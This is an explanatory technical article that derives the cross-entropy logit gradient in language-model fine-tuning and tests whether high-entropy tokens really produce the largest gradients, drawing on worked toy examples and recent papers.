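# Cross-entropy gradients and high-entropy tokens in language-model fine-tuning

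## Fine-tuning on example answers, and the claim about uncertain tokens

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a pretrained language model on example answers. A developer pairs prompts with answers worth copying and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. Each token (a word or part of a word) in each answer contributes to the adjustment, and these contributions differ greatly in size. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* that the largest contributions come from places where the model is uncertain what to write next, and that these places tend to dominate training when there are few examples.

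### Tokens, logits and probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens match words fairly well in English but not in German, where the twelve-word title of a paper by Einstein comes to 27 tokens. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all V tokens that the model can produce, and V is usually in the tens of thousands or more. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, using a neural network whose behavior depends on its parameters. The parameters are numbers that training changes, and a large model has billions of them.

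The network does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer gives one raw score for each vocabulary token, and these scores, which can be negative, are the logits, z. A function called the softmax then turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, which makes everything positive, and divides by the total, which makes everything add up to 1:

π(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

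The result, π, is the model distribution. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

That is an open place in the text, where several words would do. Other places are nearly forced. Let the sentence run on to "So long and thanks for all the fish", the title of a novel by Douglas Adams. Anyone who knows the book can supply the last word, and so can a model whose training text mentioned it often enough. Suppose that the four candidates there are "fish", "help", "memories" and "support", and that the model gives 0.97 to "fish" and 0.01 to each of the others. (These numbers are invented for the example.)

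Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied the same unevenness around 1950 with a guessing game. A player guesses a text letter by letter and is told the right letter after each mistake. In the sample that Jurafsky and Martin reprint, the player guessed every letter of "THE" but had to be told the first three letters of "ROOM" before guessing the M. Mistakes are most common at the beginnings of words and wherever many continuations are possible.

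### The loss on an answer

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a modern language model into four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of web text one token at a time. The second stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which they also call instruction tuning. The third, preference alignment, uses pairs of responses, one better and one worse. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model attempts the problems, and training raises the probability of the attempts that succeed.

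SFT keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the text. Each example has a prompt and an answer, and only the tokens of the answer enter the loss, the number that training tries to make small. A position is one place in an answer, together with all the text before it. The token that the answer has at that place is the gold token, y, and the probability that the model gives it is the gold probability, p = π(y). The loss at the position is

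ℓ = −log p

with the natural logarithm. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Textbooks call it the negative log-likelihood or the cross-entropy loss, and for a single gold token the two names come to the same thing.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its gold probabilities, and long products are awkward to work with. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is why Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, take one. For an answer of T tokens the loss is therefore

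L = −log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log p_T

The model gives the last three words of the example, "all", "the" and "fish", probabilities of 0.44, 0.77 (the figure in Jurafsky and Martin's own continuation) and 0.97. Their product is about 0.33. The three losses are 0.81, 0.26 and 0.03, which add up to about 1.1, the same as −log 0.33. Some software reports the average loss per token instead of the sum.

During training, the model predicts each token from the gold text before it, regardless of what it would have generated itself, which is called teacher forcing. Even if its most probable token after "for" were "the", it would predict the next token from the text with "all" in that place. This makes SFT a rather strict form of imitation. A farewell card could just as well read "So long and thanks for the memories", but if the training answer has "all" after "for", the loss raises only the probability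 of "all" at that position.

One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. SFT datasets are small compared with pretraining data, and Jurafsky and Martin, in a 2025 draft of their book, describe the usual practice as several epochs over instruction sets that number in the thousands. Liu and colleagues use 3,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and train for up to eight epochs, so the model can train on the same gold token in the same place eight times. From here on, low-data fine-tuning means SFT on a few thousand examples or fewer, often for several epochs.

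### Gradients and their norms

To make the loss smaller, training needs to know which way to move each parameter. The derivative of the loss with respect to one parameter tells how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives, one per parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its derivative:

θ ← θ − η ∇L

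Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. In practice, a training program sums or averages the gradients of all the tokens in a batch of answers, then makes one update.

When researchers call one token's gradient larger than another's, they nearly always mean that its norm is larger. The norm is the ordinary length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5.

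The loss on a single token has more than one gradient, though. The loss depends on the logits, which depend on the parameters, so backpropagation first computes the gradient with respect to the logits, then works backward through the network, layer by layer, to compute the gradient with respect to the parameters. The logit gradient, g, has V entries, one for each vocabulary token. Training updates the model using the parameter gradient, which has billions of entries.

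### Entropy, gold probability and loss

The word "uncertain" can refer to several different numbers, and arguments about fine-tuning go wrong easily when they run together. Entropy measures how widely the model distribution is spread:

H = −Σ_v π(v) log π(v)

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The maximum is log V, where V is the vocabulary size, which is 1.39 nats for four words and 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000.

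The formula doesn't use the gold token, so a program can compute H from the text so far, before it reads the answer's next token. The gold probability p and the loss −log p both depend on the gold token, and they carry the same information on different scales, with −log p rising as p falls. The toy example shows different combinations of entropy and gold probability. Each row gives the text so far and one token that a training answer might have next.

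| Text so far | Gold token | Entropy H | Gold probability p | Loss −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So long and thanks for | all | 1.21 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| So long and thanks for | that | 1.21 | 0.08 | 2.51 |
| So long and thanks for all the | fish | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| So long and thanks for all the | help | 0.17 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

An answer that ends in "help" gives the largest loss in the table, even though entropy at that position is low, because the model puts most of its probability on a different token. A position with low entropy and low gold probability is called a confident conflict.

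Entropy and loss are connected, which explains why people confuse them. Zhang and colleagues call −log p the surprisal of an outcome, and describe entropy as the expected surprisal of an observer whose probabilities are the true ones. In SFT, the entropy H is what the loss at a position would average if the gold tokens came from the model distribution, π. They usually come from a person or another model, whose next-token probabilities form the data distribution, q. Where q and π differ, the average loss can be well above or below the entropy.

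The formula for the size of the logit gradient includes another measure of spread, the collision probability Σ π(v)². This is the chance that two independent draws from the model distribution give the same token. It is 0.33 after "thanks for" and 0.94 after "all the".

Interest in high-entropy tokens came largely from RL. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) describes RL runs that computed the loss on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, which it calls forking tokens. Performance generally did not drop, and it improved on the larger models. High-entropy tokens therefore seemed to be the ones worth training on in RL. Liu and colleagues study similar tokens in SFT and recommend nearly the opposite.

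### The claim and its premises

Liu and colleagues compare two extremes in an appendix. In the first, the model distribution is close to uniform, so the gold token has very little probability and the squared norm of the logit gradient is close to 1. In the second, the model is confident and right, with p = 1 − ε for small ε, and they put the squared norm at about 2ε², which is 0.0002 when ε is 0.01. From this they conclude that high-entropy tokens produce disproportionately large gradients and "tend to dominate parameter updates in the low-data SFT regime". They add that this does damage by speeding up both the sharpening of the model distribution, where probability collects on fewer tokens, and the drift of the parameters away from their pretrained values.

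EKSFT is designed for using SFT as a short first stage, on a small fraction of the data, to make correct attempts common enough for RL to learn from. If the model fits those few examples too closely, its later attempts resemble one another, and RL has less variety to work with. EKSFT therefore masks the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch, along with those where the model has moved furthest from a reference model. Masked tokens are left out of the loss but stay in the text that the model reads.

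Written out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. The logit gradient is g = π − e_y, where e_y is 1 at the gold token and 0 elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues derive the same formula for classifiers in general. With "all" as the gold token after "So long and thanks for", g is (−0.56, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08), and a step against it raises the logit of "all" and lowers the other three.

2. The size of the logit gradient falls as p rises. A model that already gives the gold token nearly all the probability has little left to correct. Liu and colleagues express this as an upper limit: the squared norm of g is at most 2(1 − p).

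3. High entropy means low p. A distribution that spreads its probability over many tokens has little to give to any one of them, and the gold token is one of them. This is the step that brings entropy into the argument, since neither the formula for g nor the upper limit mentions it.

4. A large logit gradient means a large parameter gradient. Liu and colleagues do their calculation at the logits, while their conclusion concerns parameter updates, so the argument needs a link between the two. Backpropagation supplies the route. It carries g first into the output matrix, W, the last layer of the network, which turns a hidden state h (a vector of d numbers that encodes the text so far) into the V logits, and from there into all the earlier layers.

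5. The larger gradients dominate the sum over a batch. A single update combines the gradients of every answer token in the batch, confident and uncertain alike. To dominate it, the high-entropy tokens must account for most of that combined gradient, and not merely have larger gradients one by one.

6. Few data make this worse. Liu and colleagues tie the dominance to small datasets, and they speak of a limited "update budget" that masking would free for more stable positions. On this premise the same uncertain tokens do more to steer a model through 3,000 examples than they would through a much larger set.

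## The gradient at a single token

Deriving the first premise, g = π − e_y, takes a few lines of calculus. The gradient's direction and length then follow from it by basic algebra.

### Deriving the formula

With the softmax written out, the loss −log p is the negative logarithm of exp(z_y) / Σ_u exp(z_u). The logarithm of a fraction is the logarithm of the top minus the logarithm of the bottom, and the logarithm of exp(z_y) is simply z_y. The loss is therefore

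ℓ = log Σ_u exp(z_u) − z_y

The first term, called the log-sum-exp, behaves like a smoothed maximum. According to *Softmax Regression*, the section of Zhang and colleagues' textbook that contains this derivation, it exceeds the largest logit by at most log V. When one token's logit is much larger than the rest, the loss is close to that logit minus the gold logit.

Now raise a single logit, z_v, very slightly and hold the others still. The derivative of the logarithm of a sum is the derivative of the sum divided by the sum, which here is exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u). That is the softmax again, so the first term contributes π(v). The second term contributes −1 if v is the gold token and nothing if it is any other token:

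∂ℓ/∂z_v = π(v) − 1 if v = y

∂ℓ/∂z_v = π(v) if v ≠ y

As a vector, the gradient with respect to the logits is g = π − e_y, the prediction minus the observation. The gold token's entry, −(1 − p), is negative and the others are positive. The entries sum to zero because π and e_y each sum to 1. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, studies the same vector in reinforcement learning, where its sign and scale also depend on how well an attempt went. Li describes the zero sum as a conservation property, meaning that an update moves logits relative to one another but does not change their sum. Adding the same amount to every logit would not change the probabilities.

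*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the general rule that, for cross-entropy toward any target distribution Q, the gradient at each logit is the model's probability minus Q's. The gradient vanishes when the two distributions match. In ordinary SFT, Q puts all its probability on the gold token, so the gradient vanishes only when p reaches 1. If a model's probabilities after "So long and thanks for" exactly matched how often people writing farewell cards use each next word, no better prediction would be possible. Training on each card would still push the model toward the word on that card, although the pushes would cancel over many cards. A large g therefore doesn't prove that the model's probabilities are wrong.

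### Which way the logits move

In this example, the vocabulary has five tokens, A to E, with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and C is the gold token. The gradient is then g = (0.40, 0.30, −0.80, 0.08, 0.02). A step of size 1 against g, applied directly to the logits, raises the logit of C by 0.80, lowers the logit of A by 0.40, and lowers those of B, D and E by smaller amounts. The last column shows the softmax of the new logits.

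| Token | Probability before | Entry of g | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| C (gold) | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.019 |

(Training takes far smaller steps, and it moves parameters and not logits, so the probabilities in a real model can change differently.)

C's probability more than doubles. All four alternatives become less probable, and those that were most probable before the step lose the largest share of their probability. A loses 35%, B 28%, D 10% and E 5%. The step also narrows the differences between the alternatives. A was 1.33 times as probable as B before the step and is 1.21 times as probable after it.

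This happens whether or not A was a bad choice. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites cross-entropy as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the gold token receives a reward and every other token receives zero. Reinforcement learning often penalizes bad choices directly, but cross-entropy lowers the probabilities of the alternatives only because all the probabilities have to add up to 1.

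This is harmless for the photo classifier in *Softmax Regression*. If the picture shows a chicken, any probability the model gave to "cat" or "dog" was a mistake, so taking it away in proportion is sensible. But in text, several continuations can be equally good.

Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, measured how common such positions are. They computed next-token distributions for three Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models on chat, code and mathematics answers. At many positions the models spread their probability almost evenly over a small number of tokens, such as two, three or five. In another cluster of positions, the probability is spread over about ten tokens. These are largely the digits 0 to 9 in ID numbers, dates and timestamps, where the preceding text does not determine the next digit. At such a position p is about 0.1, and a step of size 1 raises the logit of the digit in the answer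 by 0.9 and lowers each of the other nine by 0.1.

Their remedy adds a second term to the loss. For each position, it takes the ten tokens that the pretrained model rated highest, drops the gold token if it is there, and penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of the rest, while leaving their combined probability free to shrink. In the five-token example, A's share of the four alternatives' combined probability falls from 50% to 46% after the step, so the extra term would push A's logit back up a little. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a mixed dataset with plain cross-entropy, its average score on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge fell from 66.8 to 58.6. With the extra term, it fell only to 65.3. ASFT, an earlier method that ties the whole distribution to the pretrained model, including the gold token, reached 60.3 in the same comparison, so staying close to the pretrained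 model does not seem to fully explain the improvement. That makes the loss of plausible alternatives a fairly credible source of the harm, at least for this model and dataset.

### The exact size

The gold entry contributes (1 − p)² to the squared norm of g, and every other token contributes π(v)²:

‖g‖² = (1 − p)² + Σ_{v≠y} π(v)²

Multiplying out the first square gives 1 − 2p + p², and the p² completes the sum over the vocabulary:

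‖g‖² = 1 − 2p + Σ_v π(v)²

The last term is the collision probability, which is 0.297 for the five tokens. Li states the formula in this form. If A is the gold token, the squared norm is 1 − 0.80 + 0.297 = 0.497, and the norm is 0.70. If C is the gold token, the norm is 0.95. The entropy at this position is 1.33 nats in both cases.

At a confident position with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, where the first token is gold, g is (−0.03, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005) and its norm is 0.03. A step of size 1 raises the gold token's probability from 0.97 to 0.971. The gradients at the uncertain position are 21 and 28 times as long, which is the contrast Liu and colleagues have in mind.

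Surprisingly, the collision probability enters with a plus sign. It is high when the model distribution is concentrated, so if p stays fixed, spreading the remaining probability over more tokens shortens the gradient. Higher entropy can lengthen the gradient only through a lower p.

How much can the spread of the other tokens matter? They share a total of 1 − p. When several numbers have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal and largest if one of them has everything. With V − 1 equal shares the sum of squares is (1 − p)²/(V − 1), and with a single share it is (1 − p)². Adding the gold entry's (1 − p)² and taking square roots gives

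√(V/(V−1)) · (1 − p) ≤ ‖g‖ ≤ √2 · (1 − p)

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove both bounds for reinforcement learning, with an extra factor for each token's weight. They then extend the bounds back through the network's layers, under some assumptions about those layers. The gradient reaches the lower bound only when all tokens except the gold one are equally probable, and the upper bound only when a single non-gold token has all of the remaining probability.

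With C as the gold token, the bounds for the five-token example are 0.89 and 1.13, and the norm of 0.95 is closer to the lower one. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the factor √(V/(V−1)) is 1.000005, so the lower bound is effectively 1 − p. The gold probability alone therefore determines the norm to within a factor of 1.41. This strongly supports the premise that the gradient shrinks as p rises. A token with a higher gold probability can have a larger gradient than another token only when their gold probabilities are fairly close. For example, a token with p = 0.3 and a single strong rival has a norm of 0.99, while a token with p = 0.1 and many tiny rivals has a norm of 0.90.

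### Other ways to measure it

The sum of the absolute values of the entries, known as the L1 norm, is even simpler. The gold entry contributes 1 − p, and the other entries contribute whatever probability the gold token does not have, which is 1 − p again:

‖g‖₁ = 2(1 − p)

The absolute values of the gradient's entries at the logits sum to exactly 2(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the target token, no matter how the other tokens divide the remaining probability. *GAW-PO* (2026) uses this in preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues wanted one direction in parameter space to represent a whole preferred answer. In a plain sum of token gradients, the few tokens to which the model gave low probability would determine that direction, so they first divide each token's gradient by 2(1 − p). They note that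 this equalizes the size of the gradients at the logits, but not of the parameter gradients.

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), a study of image classifiers, uses the ordinary norm of g, under the name EL2N, to score how much a training example matters. It reports that the CIFAR-10 photos with the lowest scores tend to be plain, typical views of their class. It also compares scores computed with and without the label, by training on the half of the photos that each score ranks highest. Only the scores that use the label did significantly better than random selection. The label-free scores were not entropy, and the data were photos rather than text, but the result suggests that a quantity computed without the gold token may not be a good substitute for one computed with it.

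EL2N is a low-compute substitute for the norm of the full parameter gradient. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (2026) states that this substitution requires the parameter gradients of different logits to be nearly orthogonal and roughly equal in norm.

### Checking the version of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues start from the same exact formula and replace the collision probability with 1, its largest possible value, to get the upper limit ‖g‖² ≤ 2(1 − p). This limit is correct but loose, because it is exact only when one token has all the probability, which makes p either 0 or 1.

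Their limit is loosest, relative to the true value, where the model is confident and right. At p = 0.99 it allows a squared gradient norm of 0.02, while the sharp bounds put the true value between 0.0001 and 0.0002. As p approaches 1, their limit shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, and the true value in proportion to (1 − p)². Confident tokens therefore produce much less gradient than the limit suggests, which if anything strengthens the contrast they want to draw.

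The paper's separate figure for the confident extreme, 2ε² at p = 1 − ε, has the right power of ε but is the top of a range that starts at ε². The squared norm reaches 2ε² when one other token holds all of the remaining probability ε, and it is close to ε² when that probability is scattered over thousands of tokens. In the confident example above, ε is 0.03 and the squared norm is 0.00115, or about 1.3ε². The paper's figure overstates the squared norm by at most a factor of two, and this error again weakens the paper's own case. At ε = 0.01, the gradient at a position with a near-uniform distribution is between 71 and 100 times as long as the gradient at the confident position.

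At the high-entropy extreme, an upper bound cannot show that any gradient is large, so they use the uniform distribution, where the squared gradient norm is 1 − 1/V. This value is correct, but it is the smallest possible when the gold token has probability 1/V, because the uniform distribution divides the remaining probability equally among the other tokens. It is also just under half the maximum squared norm of 2.

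Squared norms near 2 occur when the model is nearly sure of some other token. If the second token is gold in the earlier confident distribution, which puts 0.97 on the first token, the norm is 1.39, compared with 0.89 for a uniform distribution over five tokens. A step of size 1 lowers the first token's probability from 0.97 to 0.89 and raises the gold token's from 0.01 to 0.06. The third token's probability also rises, from 0.01 to 0.02, even though its logit falls slightly. The first token loses more probability than the gold token gains, and the difference is spread over the other tokens.

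### A loss without a limit and a gradient with one

Because the norm is at most √2 · (1 − p), it can never exceed √2. Geometrically, the norm is the distance between π and e_y. Both are lists of probabilities, and two such lists are at most √2 apart, which happens when each puts all its probability on a different token. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) and *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) both use an equivalent bound in their proofs, that moving the logits by a distance r changes the loss by at most √2 · r.

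Unlike the gradient norm, the loss has no upper limit. The table gives both for a large vocabulary. The norm is shown as a range because it also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed among the other tokens.

| Gold probability p | Loss −log p | Norm of g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 to 1.27 |
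| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.00 to 1.41 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | 1.00 to 1.41 |

At the top of the table the two columns shrink together, since −log p is close to 1 − p when p is near 1. Toward the bottom they part. Between p = 0.1 and p = 0.000001 the loss grows sixfold. Over the same stretch the norm barely changes, and a slightly different way of writing it shows by how much:

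‖g‖ = (1 − p) · √(1 + c)

Here c is the collision probability among the other tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. If the other tokens keep their proportions, c stays the same and the norm is proportional to 1 − p, so it grows by at most a ninth as p falls from 0.1 toward 0.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is bounded, even though −log p is very steep near zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is −1/p, which grows without bound as p approaches zero, but the derivative of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), so their product is −(1 − p). When a token's probability is close to zero, its loss is large, but a small change in its logit barely changes the probability.

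Loss is therefore a poor measure of the size of a token's gradient. At the five-token position, an answer that continues with E has a loss of 3.91 and one that continues with A has a loss of 0.92, a ratio of more than four. The gradient norms are 1.12 and 0.70, a ratio of 1.6. Loss and gradient norm rank tokens in much the same order, but a few tokens with very low p can make up a large share of a batch's total loss and a much smaller share of its gradient.

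Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, criticize both ends of this curve. They consider only the gold entry, whose size is 1 − p. Near p = 1 it shrinks with the remaining error, so the model approaches certainty slowly even on answers it already gets right. Near p = 0 it is largest, which they argue is both useful and dangerous. A low gold probability can mean that the answer contains a fact or reasoning step the model has not learned, in which case the developer wants a large update. It can also mean that the answer is wrong or conflicts with something the model knows well. The gold entry is the same size in all of these cases because it depends only on p.

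## When high entropy means a large gradient, and when it does not

The third premise, that high entropy means a low gold probability, links the model's uncertainty to the size of the gradient. But entropy doesn't depend on which token is gold, while the logit gradient does, so the gradient at the same position can be small or large. Entropy can therefore determine the gradient's size only on average, and calculating that average requires an assumption about how often each token is the gold one.

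### The average over possible gold tokens

The simplest assumption is that the gold token is itself a random draw from the model distribution. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Allocate, How to Learn?*, work out what follows from it. Their subject is reinforcement learning, where the assumption is true, because the model generates the tokens that it then trains on. If token k is gold with probability π(k), the average of the squared norm is

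E‖g‖² = Σ_k π(k) · (1 − 2π(k) + Σ_v π(v)²)

The 1 contributes 1, since the probabilities add up to 1. The middle term contributes −2 Σ π(v)². The last term is the same for every k, so it contributes Σ π(v)² once, and

E‖g‖² = 1 − Σ_v π(v)²

The average squared norm is one minus the collision probability, which equals the chance that two independent draws from the model distribution differ. The collision probability has a minus sign here, whereas it had a plus sign in the squared norm for a fixed gold token. A more concentrated distribution makes the gradient larger when the gold token is improbable, but it also makes improbable gold tokens rarer, and on average the second effect is stronger.

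The average squared norm is 0.70 for the five-token distribution (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02) and 0.059 for the confident one, (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005). Hardly any token drawn from the confident distribution has a squared norm near 0.059. The squared norm is about 0.001 in 97% of draws and about 1.92 in the remaining 3%, which account for 98% of the average.

The quantity 1 − Σ π(v)² is also the trace of the loss's curvature matrix with respect to the logits. This matrix is the derivative of the gradient g = π − e_y, so it describes how fast the gradient changes as the logits move. Since e_y is constant, the matrix is just the derivative of the softmax, diag(π) − ππᵀ, as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) also states. Its diagonal entries are π(v) − π(v)², which sum to 1 − Σ π(v)². Unlike the gradient, the curvature does not depend on which token is gold, so its trace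 can be computed exactly from π alone.

Entropy comes in through Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Averaging log π(v) with the probabilities π(v) as weights gives

Σ_v π(v) log π(v) ≤ log Σ_v π(v)²

The left side is −H. The collision probability is therefore at least e^(−H), and

E‖g‖² ≤ 1 − e^(−H)

Li adds that the two sides are equal only when the model distribution is uniform over the tokens with nonzero probability. With k equally likely tokens, H is log k and both sides are 1 − 1/k. The bound is 0.74 for the five-token distribution, close to the true value of 0.70, but 0.16 for the confident one, nearly three times the true value.

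The average gradient must therefore be small when entropy is low, but it isn't necessarily large when entropy is high. Liu and colleagues' argument requires more than the possibility of a large gradient.

### Long tails

Suppose the model gives 0.9 to one token and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 100,000 tokens, so that each token in the tail has a probability of one in a million. The top token adds 0.09 nats to the entropy and the tail adds 1.38, for a total of 1.48, which is more than the 1.33 nats of the five-token distribution. But the collision probability is 0.81, because the squared tail probabilities add almost nothing, so the average squared gradient norm is 0.19, compared with 0.70 for the five-token distribution. Nine times out of ten, the gold token is the top token and the norm is about 0.1.

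So of two positions, the one with higher entropy can easily have the smaller average gradient. Entropy and collision probability agree about the two extremes, the uniform distribution and certainty, but the long tail shows that they can disagree in between. An appendix by Li nevertheless states that they agree on how to order distributions from most spread out to most concentrated. Fang and colleagues rely on the same agreement when deciding how many attempts to give each problem in reinforcement learning. They want the average collision probability of the problem's tokens, but use entropy instead because they say collision probability takes too much computation. It is unclear how entropy reduces the computation, since both are sums over the vocabulary and collision probability needs no logarithms.

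Long tails of this kind seem to be uncommon in practice. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between the entropy of the full distribution and an approximation from only the 20 most probable tokens. In the long-tail example, the 20 most probable tokens account for less than 0.1 of the 1.48 nats, so the correlation would be much lower if many positions looked like that. The LP-SFT paper also cites earlier work that found peaks in the entropy of next-token distributions near log k for small whole numbers k. An entropy of log k is what k equally likely tokens would have, and for them the bound is exact. Entropy is therefore probably a decent stand-in for the average squared norm in ordinary text, with exceptions that a correlation would not reveal.

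The link between entropy and the gold probability itself is much looser. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), a paper on making models forget chosen facts, gives the range of entropies that a single value of p allows. Entropy is lowest when one other token has all the remaining probability, and highest when the rest of the vocabulary shares it equally:

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) ≤ H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(V − 1)

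For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the range is wide everywhere except near p = 1.

| Gold probability p | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 6.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 10.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 11.5 |

Conversely, when entropy is 3 nats, which is high for a language model, the gold token's probability can still be about 0.78. The third premise is therefore false as a statement about every token.

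In *GIFT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion than these ranges support. Their method is for diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. They argue that entropy is roughly proportional to the gradient's norm, and that training should therefore hide high-entropy tokens more often. One step in the argument treats the upper end of the range above as a lower bound. Another assumes that the model already gives the gold token a fairly high probability. This excludes every position where the model is confidently wrong, which is where entropy and the gradient's norm differ most. Xu and colleagues present the argument as motivation, not as proof.

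Their experiments also raise doubt about whether the size of a token's gradient is a good guide to how much weight the token should get. They fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct on about 1,000 examples and averaged its scores on four reasoning tests. The original model scored 32.6, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 34.9. Hiding tokens at a rate set by the square root of their entropy gave 35.8. When they instead set the rate by −log p, which follows the gradient's size more closely because it depends on the gold token, the score fell to 31.0.

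### Four combinations of entropy and gold probability

Since entropy and gold probability can vary separately, a position can have any combination of the two. The table gives an example of each.

| Entropy | Gold probability | Model distribution | Gold token | H | p | Norm of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005) | First | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Low | Low | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005) | Second | 0.17 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
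| High | High | 0.9 on one token, 0.1 over 100,000 | Top token | 1.48 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| High | Low | Uniform over 100,000 | Any | 11.5 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

At low entropy, the gradient is small if the gold token is the most probable one and large otherwise. The most probable token has a probability of at least e^(−H), which is 0.84 when H is 0.17, so any other token has at most 0.16. The five-token position has a more ordinary kind of uncertainty than the uniform distribution, and its gradient norm ranges from 0.70 to 1.12 depending on the gold token.

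The confident conflict has the largest gradient in the table. Its squared norm can approach 2, against just under 1 for a uniform distribution. In the conflict, g = (0.97, −0.99, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005) has two large entries, so a step against the gradient raises the gold logit and lowers the favorite's logit by nearly the same amount. Under the uniform distribution, the gold entry is also close to −1, but the decrease in the other logits is spread over 100,000 tokens, so their entries add almost nothing to the norm.

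Li, He and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that SFT treats a low-probability gold token the same way whether the model is uncertain or confident in another token, although the gold token is more likely to be useful in the first case and more likely to be noise in the second. The gold logit's gradient entry is indeed p − 1 in both cases, but the full gradient differs because it also pushes strongly against the rival token when the model is confident in it.

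Combining the exact norm formula with the inequality from the bound gives a floor under every gradient:

‖g‖² ≥ 1 − 2p + e^(−H)

When p is 0.01, the floor falls from 1.82 at an entropy of 0.17 nats to 0.98 at 11.5 nats. If p is small, low entropy guarantees a large gradient. High entropy usually means a smaller one, though a long tail can again produce exceptions.

Among frequent tokens in mathematics answers, Diao and colleagues found high entropy at connectives and abstract verbs such as "vary", "depends" and "reconstruct", where the reasoning could branch in several directions. Tokens with low entropy and high gold probability were mostly mathematical symbols, LaTeX commands such as \frac, and function words. The confident conflicts included names ("Jayden"), rare terms ("modpacks") and noise. The division may well depend on the kind of text. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* treats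 high entropy as a sign that a token carries the factual content of an answer, and low entropy as a sign of sentence structure. Its examples are short factual answers, in which the facts are the hard part to predict.

### Opposite claims about uncertain tokens

Liu and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens produce disproportionately large gradients. Four months earlier, Diao and colleagues wrote nearly the reverse, that when the model is uncertain, "the gradients are smaller and updates are gentler". Both papers start from the same loss and study the same kind of training.

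The two papers compare uncertain tokens with different things. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues compare a uniform distribution with a position where the model is confident and right, and the uncertain token has by far the larger gradient. The appendix does not cover the case where the model is confident and wrong. Diao and colleagues compare uncertain positions with these confident conflicts, and the uncertain token has the smaller gradient, by a factor of up to 1.41 in norm. Both comparisons are correct, but neither supports a general statement about high entropy.

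The gradient norm for a uniform distribution is about 30 times the norm for the confident, correct position in the table. The norm for the confident conflict is only 1.39 times the norm for the uniform distribution. A single conflict therefore doesn't outweigh a single uncertain token by much, and the number of each matters more.

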